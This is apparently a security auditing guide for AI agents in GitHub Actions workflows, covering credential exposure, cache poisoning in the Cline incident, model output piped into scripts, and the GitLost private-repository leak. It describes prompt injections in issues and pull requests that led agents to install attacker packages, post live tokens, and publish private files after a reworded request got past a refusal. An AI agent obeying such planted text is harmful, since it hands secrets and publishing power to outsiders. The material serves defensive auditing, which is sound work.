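To judge a tool list, the auditor identifies which tools the task needs, removes the rest, and asks what an outsider in full control of the model could publish or change with the tools that remain. The answer should name a concrete result, such as "post any text as a comment", because "limited access to issues" doesn't specify what the outsider could do.

An agent that labels issues doesn't need any tools, since a script can apply the label. If the maintainers give it a comment tool so that it can thank people for their reports, they also give it a way to publish secrets. A fixed message could thank people instead.

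An agent that reviews code needs to read it. For untrusted data, Google recommends starting with three tools, which list a folder, read a file and search for text, and adding shell commands only if necessary. In OpenAI's example, a second job posts Codex's final message as the review. Codex's job therefore doesn't need write access to the pull request, but the example gives it `pull-requests: write` anyway. A maintainer who copies the example can move that permission to the posting job.

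The reviewing agent can still read files, and its answer becomes public. The auditor should check whether it can read outside the project's folder and whether that folder contains anything private. Even if both checks find no problems, the review could still be misleading.

A job that repairs failing tests is much harder to restrict. It has to edit code and run the tests, and if it works on a contributor's branch, the tests can run anything the contributor wrote. The auditor should treat permission to run `npm test` as an unrestricted shell, even if it is the only command allowed. A sandbox can limit what those commands reach on the machine and the network. Beyond that, the damage an outsider can do depends on which credentials the job can access.

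## Which credentials can the job reach?

The auditor lists every credential that a program in the job could read or obtain, including ones that the model's step doesn't reference. Some don't appear in the workflow file. In the Cline compromise of February 2026, the tokens that mattered belonged to a different workflow.

### Why the whole job counts

The model's step in this workflow names one secret, the Anthropic key:

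```yaml
env:
  NPM_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.NPM_TOKEN }}
jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          prompt: Label issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
```

The `env` block at the top applies to every step of every job, so the triage step also has a token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, in its environment.

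Moving the token to the one step that needs it helps, but an agent in an earlier step could still change a script that the later step runs. On GitHub's Linux runners, programs can also normally gain administrator rights and then read the memory of the software that runs the job, which holds the secrets for later steps. The inventory should therefore include every secret named anywhere in the job.

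| Credential | Where to look | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| GITHUB_TOKEN | `permissions` on the job, then on the workflow, then the repository's default | What it can write |
| Stored secrets | `secrets.` expressions, `env` blocks, `secrets: inherit` | Which service accepts each one, and for what |
| Personal access tokens and app keys | Secrets passed as `github_token`, `GH_TOKEN` or checkout's `token` | Which other repositories they cover, and when they expire |
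| Model provider's key | The action's inputs | Its spending limit, and which other projects share it |
| Cloud identity | `id-token: write`, cloud login steps | Which accounts and registries accept this workflow |
| Credentials on disk | Checkout and login steps | Whether the agent can read the files |
| Anything on a self-hosted runner | `runs-on`, and the person who maintains the machine | What earlier jobs left behind |

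The entry `secrets: inherit` gives a reusable workflow all of its caller's secrets, so the auditor has to look those up too.

### What the job's own token can do

GitHub documents two default permission settings for `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Under the permissive one, the token can write to code, issues, pull requests, packages and deployments, among other things. Under the restricted one, it can only read code and packages. Once a workflow has a `permissions` block, nearly every permission missing from the block is set to `none`. A block on a single job replaces the workflow's block for that job, so a job can have broad permissions even if the workflow's block is narrow.

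Some permissions cover more than their names suggest. With `contents: write`, a job can change tags and releases as well as code. With `actions: write`, it can delete saved caches and start manually triggered workflows, including ones whose credentials grant more access.

An action can read `GITHUB_TOKEN` from GitHub's context even if the workflow doesn't pass it, so maintainers have to limit the token's access through `permissions`. A personal access token is harder to limit from the workflow file. It acts on behalf of a user account, may cover every repository that account can change, and keeps working after the job ends.

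### Cloud identities

A job can access a cloud account without a stored password. It requests a signed OpenID Connect (OIDC) token from GitHub, which identifies the workflow, and exchanges it for a short-lived credential. GitHub says that cloud providers, package registries and other hosted services accept these tokens.

A job can also gain cloud access by exchanging an identity token for credentials, which a search for `secrets.` will miss. The auditor should look for the `id-token: write` permission, which even GitHub's permissive default does not grant. A triage job may have it for a legitimate reason, since Anthropic's action can use it to obtain a GitHub token through Anthropic's own app. But any program in the job can then request an identity token. If the cloud account accepts tokens from every workflow in the repository, the triage job can take on the same role as the deployment job.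 The auditor therefore also has to read the cloud account's rule for accepting tokens.

Cloud login steps usually leave the credential in a file or an environment variable so that later steps can use it. An agent that runs after the login can use it too.

### The token that checkout leaves behind

The checkout action needs a token to download private code. By default it keeps the token on the machine afterward, so that later `git` commands work without another login. Up to version 5, it wrote the token into `.git/config`, a settings file inside the project's folder. The token was in base64, an encoding anyone can reverse.

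Isbarov and colleagues found this store after three simpler attempts failed. In their tests, the Codex sandbox removed the token from the environment of the agent's commands, and network rules blocked connections to an attacker's server. But the sandbox let the agent read the `.git` folder. A pull request description that asked for the relevant setting led `gpt-4o-mini` to post the live token in a comment in all five runs. The same request failed on `gpt-5` and `gpt-5.4`.

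One setting stops checkout from keeping the token:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
  with:
    persist-credentials: false
```

In tests, this setting stopped three of nine attacks delivered by pull request, and the agents still completed all five ordinary review tasks. The setting didn't stop the four attacks on the reviewer's judgement, the theft of the Gemini key, or the attack that runs up the model bill. A workflow that later pushes a commit needs another way to log in, preferably in a separate job.

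The checkout action still leaves the token on the machine by default. Since version 6, it has saved the token in a separate file under `$RUNNER_TEMP`, the runner's temporary folder, according to GitHub's notes for the action. GitHub's code change, *Persist creds to a separate file*, leaves a pointer to that file in `.git/config`. The separate file helps if the agent can read only the project's folder, but an agent with a shell can follow the pointer. GitInject's Claude reviewer used version 6, and the token theft through CLAUDE.md still worked.

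The Claude result is clearer and better evidence about checkout than the Gemini result. The paper describes the Gemini agent finding GITHUB_TOKEN in the temporary folder, but elsewhere states that this workflow sets `persist-credentials: false` and never writes the token to disk.

The notes for version 7 list no further change to how the action stores the token. Version 7 does add the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input, which turns off the new block on fetching a fork's code. If a workflow sets it, an outsider's code may be in a job that holds the project's credentials. The auditor should check every checkout step in the job, including those inside composite actions, because any step without `persist-credentials: false` leaves the token behind.

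### A key in the parent process

When one program starts another, the new program normally gets a copy of the first one's environment variables. Google's Gemini CLI removes the Gemini API key from that copy before it runs a shell command, so a command that prints its own environment doesn't show the key. The key remains in the CLI's own environment because the CLI needs it to call the model.

Programs running under the same user account can usually read each other's environment variables. In GitInject, a command started by Gemini recovered the key from its parent process this way, much as Copilot's shell did in Guan's attack. The workflow's tool list contained only five shell commands, all for reading or printing text.

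Changing the checkout setting has no effect on this store. Restricting the agent's tools blocked the command the researchers used, though they note that other ways to reach the key may remain. A stronger fix is to run the agent's commands under a different user account or in a container that can't see the parent process. Some designs keep secrets out of the agent's container. When a vendor's documentation says that a client "removes" or "filters" secrets, the auditor should find out which process still has them and whether the agent's commands can inspect it.

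### Self-hosted runners

A self-hosted runner belongs to the project or its company and, unlike GitHub's standard runners, may run many jobs. It can contain SSH keys, package registry logins and cloud credential files that don't appear in any workflow. If it is a cloud virtual machine, programs on it may also be able to obtain the machine's cloud identity.

An attacker who runs code on a self-hosted runner can leave behind a program that waits for a later job and reads its secrets. The inventory for a self-hosted runner therefore includes the credentials of every job that uses the machine. Deleting and rebuilding the machine after each job removes leftover files and programs, but the rebuilt machine still has its cloud identity and its access to the company's network.

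Isbarov and colleagues did not test self-hosted runners, so their results can't show how often attacks would succeed on them. The auditor needs a description of the runner machine from whoever maintains it.

### Cline's triage job

On December 21, 2025, the makers of the coding agent Cline added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that the workflow exposed the company's publishing tokens and explained how in *Clinejection*.

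Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt. Claude had an unrestricted shell and tools for editing files and fetching web pages. The job's credentials looked more limited. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, its token could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. The only other secret was the Anthropic key.

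The job could also write to a cache that Cline's nightly release workflow used. An auditor who missed this access would have recorded a stolen model key and some vandalized issues as the worst outcome.

### How the cache connected triage to publishing

Installing a JavaScript project's dependencies takes time, so many workflows save the installed packages in GitHub's cache and restore them on the next run. Cline's nightly workflow did this with a step like the following:

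```yaml
- uses: actions/cache@v4
  with:
    path: node_modules
    key: ${{ runner.os }}-npm-${{ hashFiles('package-lock.json') }}
```

The key is the name of the saved entry. It depends on the operating system and on `package-lock.json`, which lists the exact version of each dependency. In a public repository, anyone can read that file and work out the key.

At the time, every workflow that ran on the default branch could read and write the same cache, even if its file had no caching step. Cline had restricted the triage job's token, but this didn't limit the job's access to the cache. According to GitHub's cache action documentation, caching has its own internal authentication and doesn't use GITHUB_TOKEN.

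An attacker still couldn't overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one requires `actions: write`, which the triage job lacked. But a repository gets 10 GB of cache by default, and GitHub removes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds that. GitHub used to do this about once a day, so an attacker had to fill the cache, wait, and break in again. On November 20, 2025, GitHub began removing the excess immediately, which made it possible to replace an entry within a single run.

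Khan describes an attack that starts with one issue:

1. The issue's title leads Claude to install a package, and the package's installation script runs the attacker's code on the runner.
2. That code writes more than 10 GB of junk to the cache, and GitHub removes the genuine entries.
3. The code saves altered dependencies under the keys that the nightly workflow looks for.
4. At about 2 AM UTC, the nightly workflow restores the altered files, and the attacker's code runs in a job that has the publishing tokens.

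Those tokens were for nightly test versions, but they could also be used to publish production versions. Cline distributed its editor extension through Open VSX and Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace. Both marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher owned the nightly and production extensions. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool.

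Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache, and the company told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval. An attacker with a nightly token could bypass both protections by publishing directly to the registry.

### From the first report to the unauthorized release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow. |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. |
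| January 8 to February 7 | Khan tries two more emails and a direct message to Cline's chief executive. He gets no reply beyond a ticket number. |
| January 31 to February 3 | Some of Cline's nightly publishing runs fail in an unusual way. |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and begins replacing its tokens. |
| February 10 | An anonymous person emails Khan and claims to have working npm and Open VSX tokens. Khan passes this on to Cline. |
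| February 11 | Cline replies that it has revoked all the earlier publishing tokens. |
| February 17, 3:26 AM Pacific time | Somebody uses the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. |
| February 17, by 11:30 AM | Cline releases version 2.4.0, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the right token. |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on February 9. Its staff checked npm's token page for the organization, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. The exposed token kept working for another eight days, even though Khan had forwarded a warning that somebody had it.

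Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline found no unauthorized versions of its VS Code or JetBrains extensions and no unauthorized changes to its source code. The company describes the effect on users as low, but the attacker could have used the same token and the same kind of script to deliver malware.

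### What Khan showed, and what is known of the attacker

Khan tested the prompt injection in a copy of Cline's repository with his own API key. His only change to the workflow was to turn on detailed logging. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted installation command in every attempt, though he doesn't give the number of attempts. He did not poison Cline's real cache or take its tokens.

Khan had carried out the cache step elsewhere. In December 2025 he found a test workflow in a repository that Google's Angular team uses for its development tools. The workflow had a read-only token and no secrets, but an outsider could run commands in it by putting them in a branch name. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how he filled the cache and planted altered dependencies. A scheduled workflow later restored them, and he received an access token for the team's bot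 account the next day. The token could change labels in the main Angular repository but not its code. Khan described how an attacker could get from there to the code, but he did not try it. Google paid him $31,337. No model was involved, so the case is evidence only for the cache route.

Much less is known about who attacked Cline. Cline confirms that a third party used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0. The failed runs suggest that somebody had poisoned the cache before Khan published anything. In those runs, the final cleanup step of checkout failed without any output. The same failure occurs when Cacheract, Khan's public tool for testing cache attacks, malfunctions.

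Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the injection. Khan calls the triage job the most obvious way in, but says he can't tell whether the attacker used it. It is also unclear whether the same person poisoned the cache, sent the anonymous email and published the package. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the publisher exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, which the evidence doesn't establish. An auditor can cite the Cline incident as proof that the job exposed the tokens and that somebody misused one of them, but not as proof that a prompt injection caused the February release.

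### Is the cache route still open?

Cache poisoning was a known technique before anyone used it with an agent. Khan described it in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), after finding jobs that ran outsiders' code but seemed safe because they had a read-only token and no secrets. An attacker used the same technique against the open-source project TanStack in May 2026. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* traces that attack to a pull request job that could write to the cache regardless of its `permissions` block.

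GitHub restricted this route the following month. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) explains that a job now has read-only access to the default branch's cache if the run uses that branch and people other than the project's collaborators can trigger the event. The announcement doesn't mention the `issues` trigger, but a job like Cline's meets both conditions, so an attacker who took over such a job today should not be able to plant a cache entry.

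Runs started by `push`, `schedule` or `workflow_dispatch` can still write to the cache. Scheduled and manually started triage jobs therefore still have this weakness if the agent has a shell and reads issues filed by strangers.

Jobs that can't write to the cache can still read it. GitHub advises maintainers never to store secrets there and to treat restored files as untrusted input.

To check for this route, the auditor lists the jobs that call a model and can write to the default branch's cache, then looks for jobs with more privileged credentials that restore from it. Searching for `actions/cache` isn't enough, because other actions can also use the cache. In the Angular case, caching was an option of the action that installs Node.js, which was itself called by another action.

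### Keeping release credentials out of reach

The simplest protection is to run the model in a job that has no release credentials. Each job gets its own `permissions` block and only the secrets it needs. On GitHub's runners, separate jobs also get separate machines, so the agent can't change a script that the release job will run later. The agent may still influence that job through the cache, files passed between jobs, or code it commits.

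Release jobs should install fresh dependencies instead of restoring them from a cache. Khan recommends this for any job with production publishing secrets, and in its CodeQL documentation, GitHub warns against caching in release workflows. Cline removed caching from its publishing workflows on February 9. Installing from scratch adds a few minutes to each release.

Nightly and production versions need different publishing identities, and giving two tokens different names in the repository's settings doesn't provide them. The auditor has to check each registry to see what each token can publish. For Cline, Khan suggested a separate npm package for nightly versions and a separate publisher account for the extensions.

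GitHub can also attach secrets to an environment, a named set of rules for jobs that deploy or publish:

```yaml
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
```

If the `release` environment requires a reviewer, GitHub doesn't start this job or give it the environment's secrets until somebody approves. The workflow file shows only the environment's name, so the auditor has to check the repository's settings to see whether it requires a reviewer. Approval confirms that a maintainer wanted a release, but it doesn't reveal a poisoned cache, and it can't protect production if another job can use an equivalent token without approval.

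The `id-token` permission in this example lets the job publish without a stored token. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts the workflow's OIDC identity and issues a short-lived credential. Cline now publishes to npm this way, so an attacker can no longer steal a token and use it a week later. But code running in the publishing job can still request a credential and use it immediately, which is another reason to keep caches out of that job.

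Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, which maintainers have to turn on. The release job uploads a version, and a person has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. GitHub, which runs npm, says this separates automation's credentials from the power to publish.

After a suspected theft, maintainers should disable the vulnerable workflow, stop release jobs from using the cache and delete the existing entries before they replace the project's tokens. If a poisoned entry is still in the cache, the next release job may leak the new tokens to the attacker.

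They then have to confirm that the old token no longer works. Cline now tests the credential itself, or matches its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page. A maintainer can test a token by revoking it at the registry and then using it for a harmless request, such as looking up which account it belongs to, which the registry should reject. It's best to do this before overwriting the secret in GitHub's settings, because GitHub doesn't display stored secrets and there may be no other copy of the old one.

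## What happens to the model's output?

A model with no tools or credentials can still cause harm if a later step acts on its output. In this Prompt-to-Script flow, an ordinary script does the damage, often with write permission that the maintainers withheld from the model. The auditor therefore traces each output from the model call to every command, API request or decision that uses it.

The search starts with the names under which each action makes its answer available. Wang and colleagues list them for the most widely used actions:

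| Action | Names to search for |
|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | `structured_output`, `execution_file` |
| Codex Action | `final-message`, `output-file` |
| Gemini CLI Action | `summary` |
| GitHub AI Inference | `response`, `response-file` |

The workflow can also pass on the model's answer in a comment, a saved file, or a shell variable if it calls the model from the command line.

### From an issue to a label in OpenAI's Codex repository

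The labelling workflow in `openai/codex` passes an answer from one job to another. This fragment is adapted from a simplified version in the paper:

```yaml
jobs:
  get-labels:
    outputs:
      labels: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        with:
          allow-users: "*"
          prompt: |
            Suggest labels, as JSON, for:
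            ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
  apply-labels:
    needs: get-labels
    steps:
      - env:
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          ANSWER: ${{ needs.get-labels.outputs.labels }}
        run: |
          for label in $(echo "$ANSWER" | jq -r '.labels[]'); do
            gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$label"
          done
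```

A stranger's words pass through it as follows:

1. The stranger opens an issue, and GitHub inserts its title and body into the prompt. The asterisk lets any user start Codex.
2. Codex answers in JSON, a text format for structured data, for example `{"labels": ["bug"]}`. The action makes the answer available as `final-message`.
3. The first job publishes `final-message` as a job output called `labels`.
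4. The second job copies that output into an environment variable, and `jq`, a program that reads JSON, extracts each label.
5. The `gh issue edit` command adds the labels to the issue, using the second job's token.

Codex is an agent, so this workflow also has a Prompt-to-Agent flow, but the last four steps would work the same way if Codex had no tools. Splitting the work into two jobs means the model's job doesn't need permission to change issues, but the stranger can still influence the value that the second job receives.

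This script takes the issue number from the event, so the model can't choose a different issue, and puts the label in a quoted variable, so the shell doesn't run it as a command. However, it doesn't check the label against the ones a triage job should use, so an outsider who steers the model's answer can add any label that exists in the repository. That hardly matters if labels only sort issues, but it's serious if a maintainer or another workflow treats one of them as approval. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

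### Most confirmed cases had no agent

Of the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable, 419 had a Prompt-to-Script flow, 103 had a Prompt-to-Agent flow, and 26 of these had both. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which by default only takes in text and returns text, accounted for 393 cases. All other actions together accounted for 103, the same as the number of Prompt-to-Agent cases, so it appears that nearly all the Prompt-to-Script cases came from `ai-inference`. An auditor who looked only for agents would have missed about four fifths of the exploitable workflows.

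Copies of one flawed GitHub template make up some of this majority, but not most of it. If all 93 copies were among the confirmed cases and were removed, 326 of the remaining 403 cases (81%) would still be Prompt-to-Script.

The figures don't show that plain model calls are more dangerous than agents, because the default caller checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions kept many agent workflows out of the count. The researchers also confirmed the cases by manual review, which doesn't measure how often a model would give the answer an attacker wants.

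In 391 cases the flow could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and in 307 it reached a shell or a tool. At most 103 of those 307 involved an agent, so at least 204 went through a plain model call. The paper doesn't report in how many of these an outsider could run a command of their choice.

Maintainers have taken the reports seriously. The paper lists 26 workflows whose maintainers responded, and 20 of those workflows had a Prompt-to-Script flow. OWASP has fixed one of these, `moderator.yml` in its mobile-security testing guide.

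### Output pasted into a shell script

GitHub's template for summarizing new issues asked `ai-inference` for a one-paragraph summary and posted it with a line like this:

```yaml
run: gh issue comment "$ISSUE" --body '${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}'
```

This is ordinary script injection, with the model's summary in place of an issue title. A single quotation mark in the summary can end the quoted text. An injected command would have access to the job's token, which could write to issues.

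The attacker has to get a particular string into the summary. That may be easier than persuading an agent to misuse a tool, because a summary can legitimately repeat words from the issue. The fault can also show up without an attacker, since an apostrophe, as in "the button doesn't work", leaves the shell with an unfinished string and the step fails. Failed runs with an unmatched quotation mark error are therefore a useful sign of this fault.

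The right check is to pass the answer as data:

```yaml
env: { RESPONSE: "${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}" }
run: gh issue comment "$ISSUE" --body "$RESPONSE"
```

An environment variable is enough here because a shell reads the text. The old template defined `RESPONSE` but didn't use it. GitHub corrected the line in late February 2026, but projects that had copied the template kept the old version until someone changed it.

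The same fault occurs wherever another program reads the answer as code. A workflow might pass the answer to `eval`, which runs text as a command, or insert it into the JavaScript of an `actions/github-script` step. It might also write the answer to the file named in `$GITHUB_ENV`, which sets environment variables for later steps. Each line of that file can define a variable, so an answer containing a line break may set one the maintainers never intended. The short form of the Trail of Bits check looks for `eval`, `exec` and `$()`, none of which appears in the old template, so the auditor should also search for the output names.

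### Output used as an argument or an API value

Safe quoting makes the shell treat a value as text, but the value can still be wrong. If it begins with a hyphen, a program may interpret it as an option. More often, the value is an ordinary label, issue number, branch name or file path that the outsider was not authorized to choose.

For a label, the script can compare the answer with a fixed list:

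```shell
case "$LABEL" in
  bug|question|documentation)
    gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
  *)
    exit 1 ;;
esac
```

If the model's answer is not on the list of allowed labels, the job stops. The list has to be in the script, because a list in the prompt doesn't restrict what the model can output. It should also leave out labels that give permission for something, such as "safe to review".

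When the answer has several parts, a typed schema helps by specifying which fields the answer must contain and what each may hold, such as a whole number or one of five words. A program can then reject an answer with missing fields, extra fields or free text in place of a label. The program has to check the answer after the model responds, since asking for JSON in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the answer will match the schema.

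An answer can pass a schema and still do harm, as Google's example workflow for scheduled triage shows. It gave Gemini a batch of issues and asked for issue numbers with the labels to set. Suppose the batch contains issues 57 and 58, and Gemini returns this:

```json
{"issue_number": 12, "labels": ["bug"]}
```

Nobody asked for a change to issue 12, but the JSON is valid, 12 is a whole number, and "bug" is an approved label. Wang and colleagues found that the workflow checked the labels but not the issue number, so text in one issue could make the workflow relabel an unrelated issue or pull request. The API call replaces all existing labels, so the change could also remove a label that maintainers relied on.

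To close this gap, the script has to check that the number is in the batch it sent. A hostile issue 57 could still get issue 58 mislabelled, because both numbers are in the batch. Making a separate model call for each issue and taking the number from the workflow's own data prevents that too.

### Output used as a decision

Suppose a workflow uses a model to check whether a pull request is safe and merges it if the model returns `{"decision": "approve"}`. Even if the maintainers quote the value properly, enforce a schema and allow only "approve" and "reject", an outsider who misleads the model into returning "approve" can still get an unsafe pull request merged.

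A person has to look at the evidence before making a consequential decision. The model can draft a review or suggest an order for reading pull requests, but a maintainer reads the change itself before approving the merge. If the maintainer reads only the model's verdict, an outsider still only has to mislead the model. The job that carries out the decision should use the exact output the maintainer saw, because calling the model again after approval could produce a different answer.

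Some decisions can be automated in one direction only. For example, a workflow might let a model send a pull request for extra review but never waive a review that the project's rules require. An outsider who controls the model's answer can then waste the maintainers' time or avoid the extra review, but cannot get the code merged. The auditor can test for this by checking what the workflow does with each possible answer, including an empty one. A script that treats anything other than "reject" as approval will approve when the model call fails.

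### How GitHub Agentic Workflows handles output

GitHub Agentic Workflows has several of these checks built in. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the system's designers assumed the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse its permitted channels.

The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the language model, and a gateway in another container holds the credentials for the agent's MCP tools. The agent can use both services but has no direct access to the key or the credentials. This separation protects against attacks like the ones that read secrets from Gemini's and Copilot's parent processes.

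While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. To post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a proposal, which the system stores until the agent has finished. Automated checks then test whether each proposal is a type of change the maintainers allowed and is within a set limit, such as three pull requests per run. Further checks remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with write permission applies what is left.

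This deals well with pasted output, because maintainers don't have to write a shell script to handle the agent's answer. It also limits the kinds of change an outsider can cause. But GitHub's word "vetted" doesn't mean a person has looked at the proposal. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can publish content or even merge a pull request automatically, and its settings determine whether review is required. A maintainer who allows automatic merging has the same decision problem as before.

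The system also tries to stop one run from planting data for another, as in the cache attack Khan described for Cline. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* sorts runs into four trust levels (merged, approved, unapproved and none). Each level has its own branch of the agents' cache memory, and only runs at that level write to it.

### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on a workflow built this way. The workflow, which Levi describes in *GitLost*, replied to issues in a public repository. When somebody assigned an issue, the workflow gave the agent the title and body and let the agent post a comment. The agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

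The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. Its routine questions included requests for the README files of the public repository and a private one. The agent fetched both files and posted their contents in a public comment. Noma used its own repositories for the test, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), so no real organization lost any data.

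The model refused the private request when it was made on its own. Levi tried variations and found that the model complied when the request began with "Additionally", which made it look like part of a task already under way. Expert Insights attributes the refusal to GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file reproduced in MCP Directory's *GitLost* selects Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted all 200 attacks in Anthropic's constrained coding test.

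Levi calls the attacker unauthenticated, but opening an issue requires a GitHub account. An outsider also normally can't assign an issue in somebody else's repository, so the attack relied on a maintainer or an automated process to do it. Levi writes that automation assigned the test issue, while MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

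### The settings that made the leak possible

The workflow's `permissions` block gave the agent read access to its own repository and no write access. A second credential that could read the private repository made the leak possible. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's GitHub tools can read the current repository and public ones by default, but need a personal access token or an app to read other private repositories.

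The `allowed-repos` setting can narrow this further, but it defaults to `all`, which means every repository the token can read. Noma's file doesn't include this setting or mention the extra token. Noma may have supplied the token through a secret named `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, which the system uses automatically even if the workflow never refers to it. An auditor who read only the workflow file would have seen read-only permissions and a single allowed comment, so the credential inventory has to include any repository or organization secret with this name.

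Leaving `allowed-repos` at `all` also weakens the limits on where an agent may write. GitHub's gateway documentation, *gh-aw-mcpg*, describes separate rules for reading and writing. The compiler derives the write rule from the read rule, and GitHub documents that a read setting of `all` or `public` produces a rule that accepts every write. MCP Directory found that rule in the compiled version of Noma's workflow.

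Several developers objected that GitLost was not a vulnerability in GitHub. The researchers had created a broad token and given it to an agent that answered strangers, although GitHub advises giving tokens access to as few repositories as possible. The developers are right that the default settings would have prevented the leak. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some organizations probably use one token for everything for convenience. Nobody has measured how many do. GitLost is therefore best understood as the result of a plausible misconfiguration, and an auditor should report it only where an agent both has a broad credential and reads text from outsiders.

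Keeping the token out of the agent's container made no difference, because the gateway used it on the agent's behalf. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* quotes Levi as explaining that the agent's permissions covered private repositories while its input came from a public one.

### Why the checks on the comment didn't help

The agent stayed within the workflow's limit of one comment. A README needn't contain a password or a suspicious link, so a filter for those has nothing to remove. A schema would also have accepted the comment, since its body is free text.

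Reading the content more carefully would help only a little. The private README looked like any other, so a reliable check has to track where the text came from. The system could record that the agent has read a private repository and then block that run from writing anywhere public. This would also stop leaks that a search for matching text could miss, such as when the agent paraphrases or encodes the file.

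The simpler solution is to limit what the model can read in the first place. A plain model call that receives only a public issue can't publish a private file, however badly it behaves. For an agent in a public repository, maintainers can use this setting:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current
```

They should also remove the broad token, because another tool or a custom job might still use it. If the agent needs private material to answer public questions, a person should read each reply before the workflow posts it, and should know which repositories the agent read.

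### What GitHub changed

GitHub did not answer The Register's request for comment, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it when the article appeared. The Next Web also wrote that the flaw had no code fix.

GitHub was nevertheless working on safeguards that stop data from flowing from private repositories to public places. The gateway's specification already described them, and GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on July 12, let maintainers switch them off with a setting called `private-to-public-flows`. The value `allow` disables the safeguards for every tool server, while a list of servers exempts only those servers, and only from the check on whether the destination is public. In strict mode, the compiler rejects `allow` but accepts a list. The description of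 the change doesn't mention GitLost, so the change may not have been a response to Noma.

An auditor should search for `private-to-public-flows` and treat any use of it as a deliberate exception that needs a reason. The workflow must also use compiler and gateway versions that enforce the safeguards. A project that compiled its workflow before the change may still be running the old YAML file.

GitHub Agentic Workflows can also scan proposed output for threats before applying it. The comments on the same code change show that the scanner failed to produce a result in one of GitHub's own runs. The workflow was in warning mode, so it created the pull request anyway and attached a notice saying it needed manual review. The auditor should check whether a detected threat or a scanner failure stops the write or only adds a warning.

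A live test can show whether private data can still get out. The maintainers create a private repository with one harmless file and give the workflow's existing credential access to the repository if the credential's normal scope would include it. They then use an account outside the organization to open an issue that asks for the file's contents. The outside account matters because, for public repositories, GitHub automatically hides content below the "approved" level of trust from the agent's tools, and a maintainer's issue might pass that filter when a stranger's would not. If the agent refuses, the auditor still needs to check the gateway's log to see whether the tools could have read the file, because the next version of the request might succeed.

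## What does pinning a version protect?

All the checks so far assume that a job runs the code its maintainers reviewed. Most workflows don't guarantee this, because they refer to actions by names that someone else can repoint to different code. An attacker who takes over an action doesn't need prompt injection, because their code runs as an ordinary step and can reach every credential available to the job. A caller check doesn't help, since the code also runs when a maintainer starts the job. Using a model that resists injection or limiting its tools doesn't help either.

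### Branches, tags and hashes

The part of a `uses` line after the `@` sign determines which version of an action GitHub downloads:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@main
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
- uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
- uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1 # v7.0.1
```

The first line names a branch, which moves forward with every new commit. The next two name tags, which are labels attached to a commit. Maintainers usually leave a tag like `v7.0.1` alone but move `v7` to each new release in the series, so that users get fixes without editing their workflows. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can normally move either tag. GitHub looks up the name on each run, so a tag that pointed to safe code during a review can later point to different code, with no change in the project that uses it.

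The last line uses a full commit hash. Git calculates the hash from the commit's contents and history, so different code has a different hash. GitHub stopped accepting shortened hashes in 2021. Houwing notes that this left the full hash as the only way to pin an action to code that cannot change. A hash does not show that the code is safe or who wrote it. The comment after the hash is only a note for people and update tools, and GitHub doesn't check whether it is accurate.

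### The attack on tj-actions/changed-files

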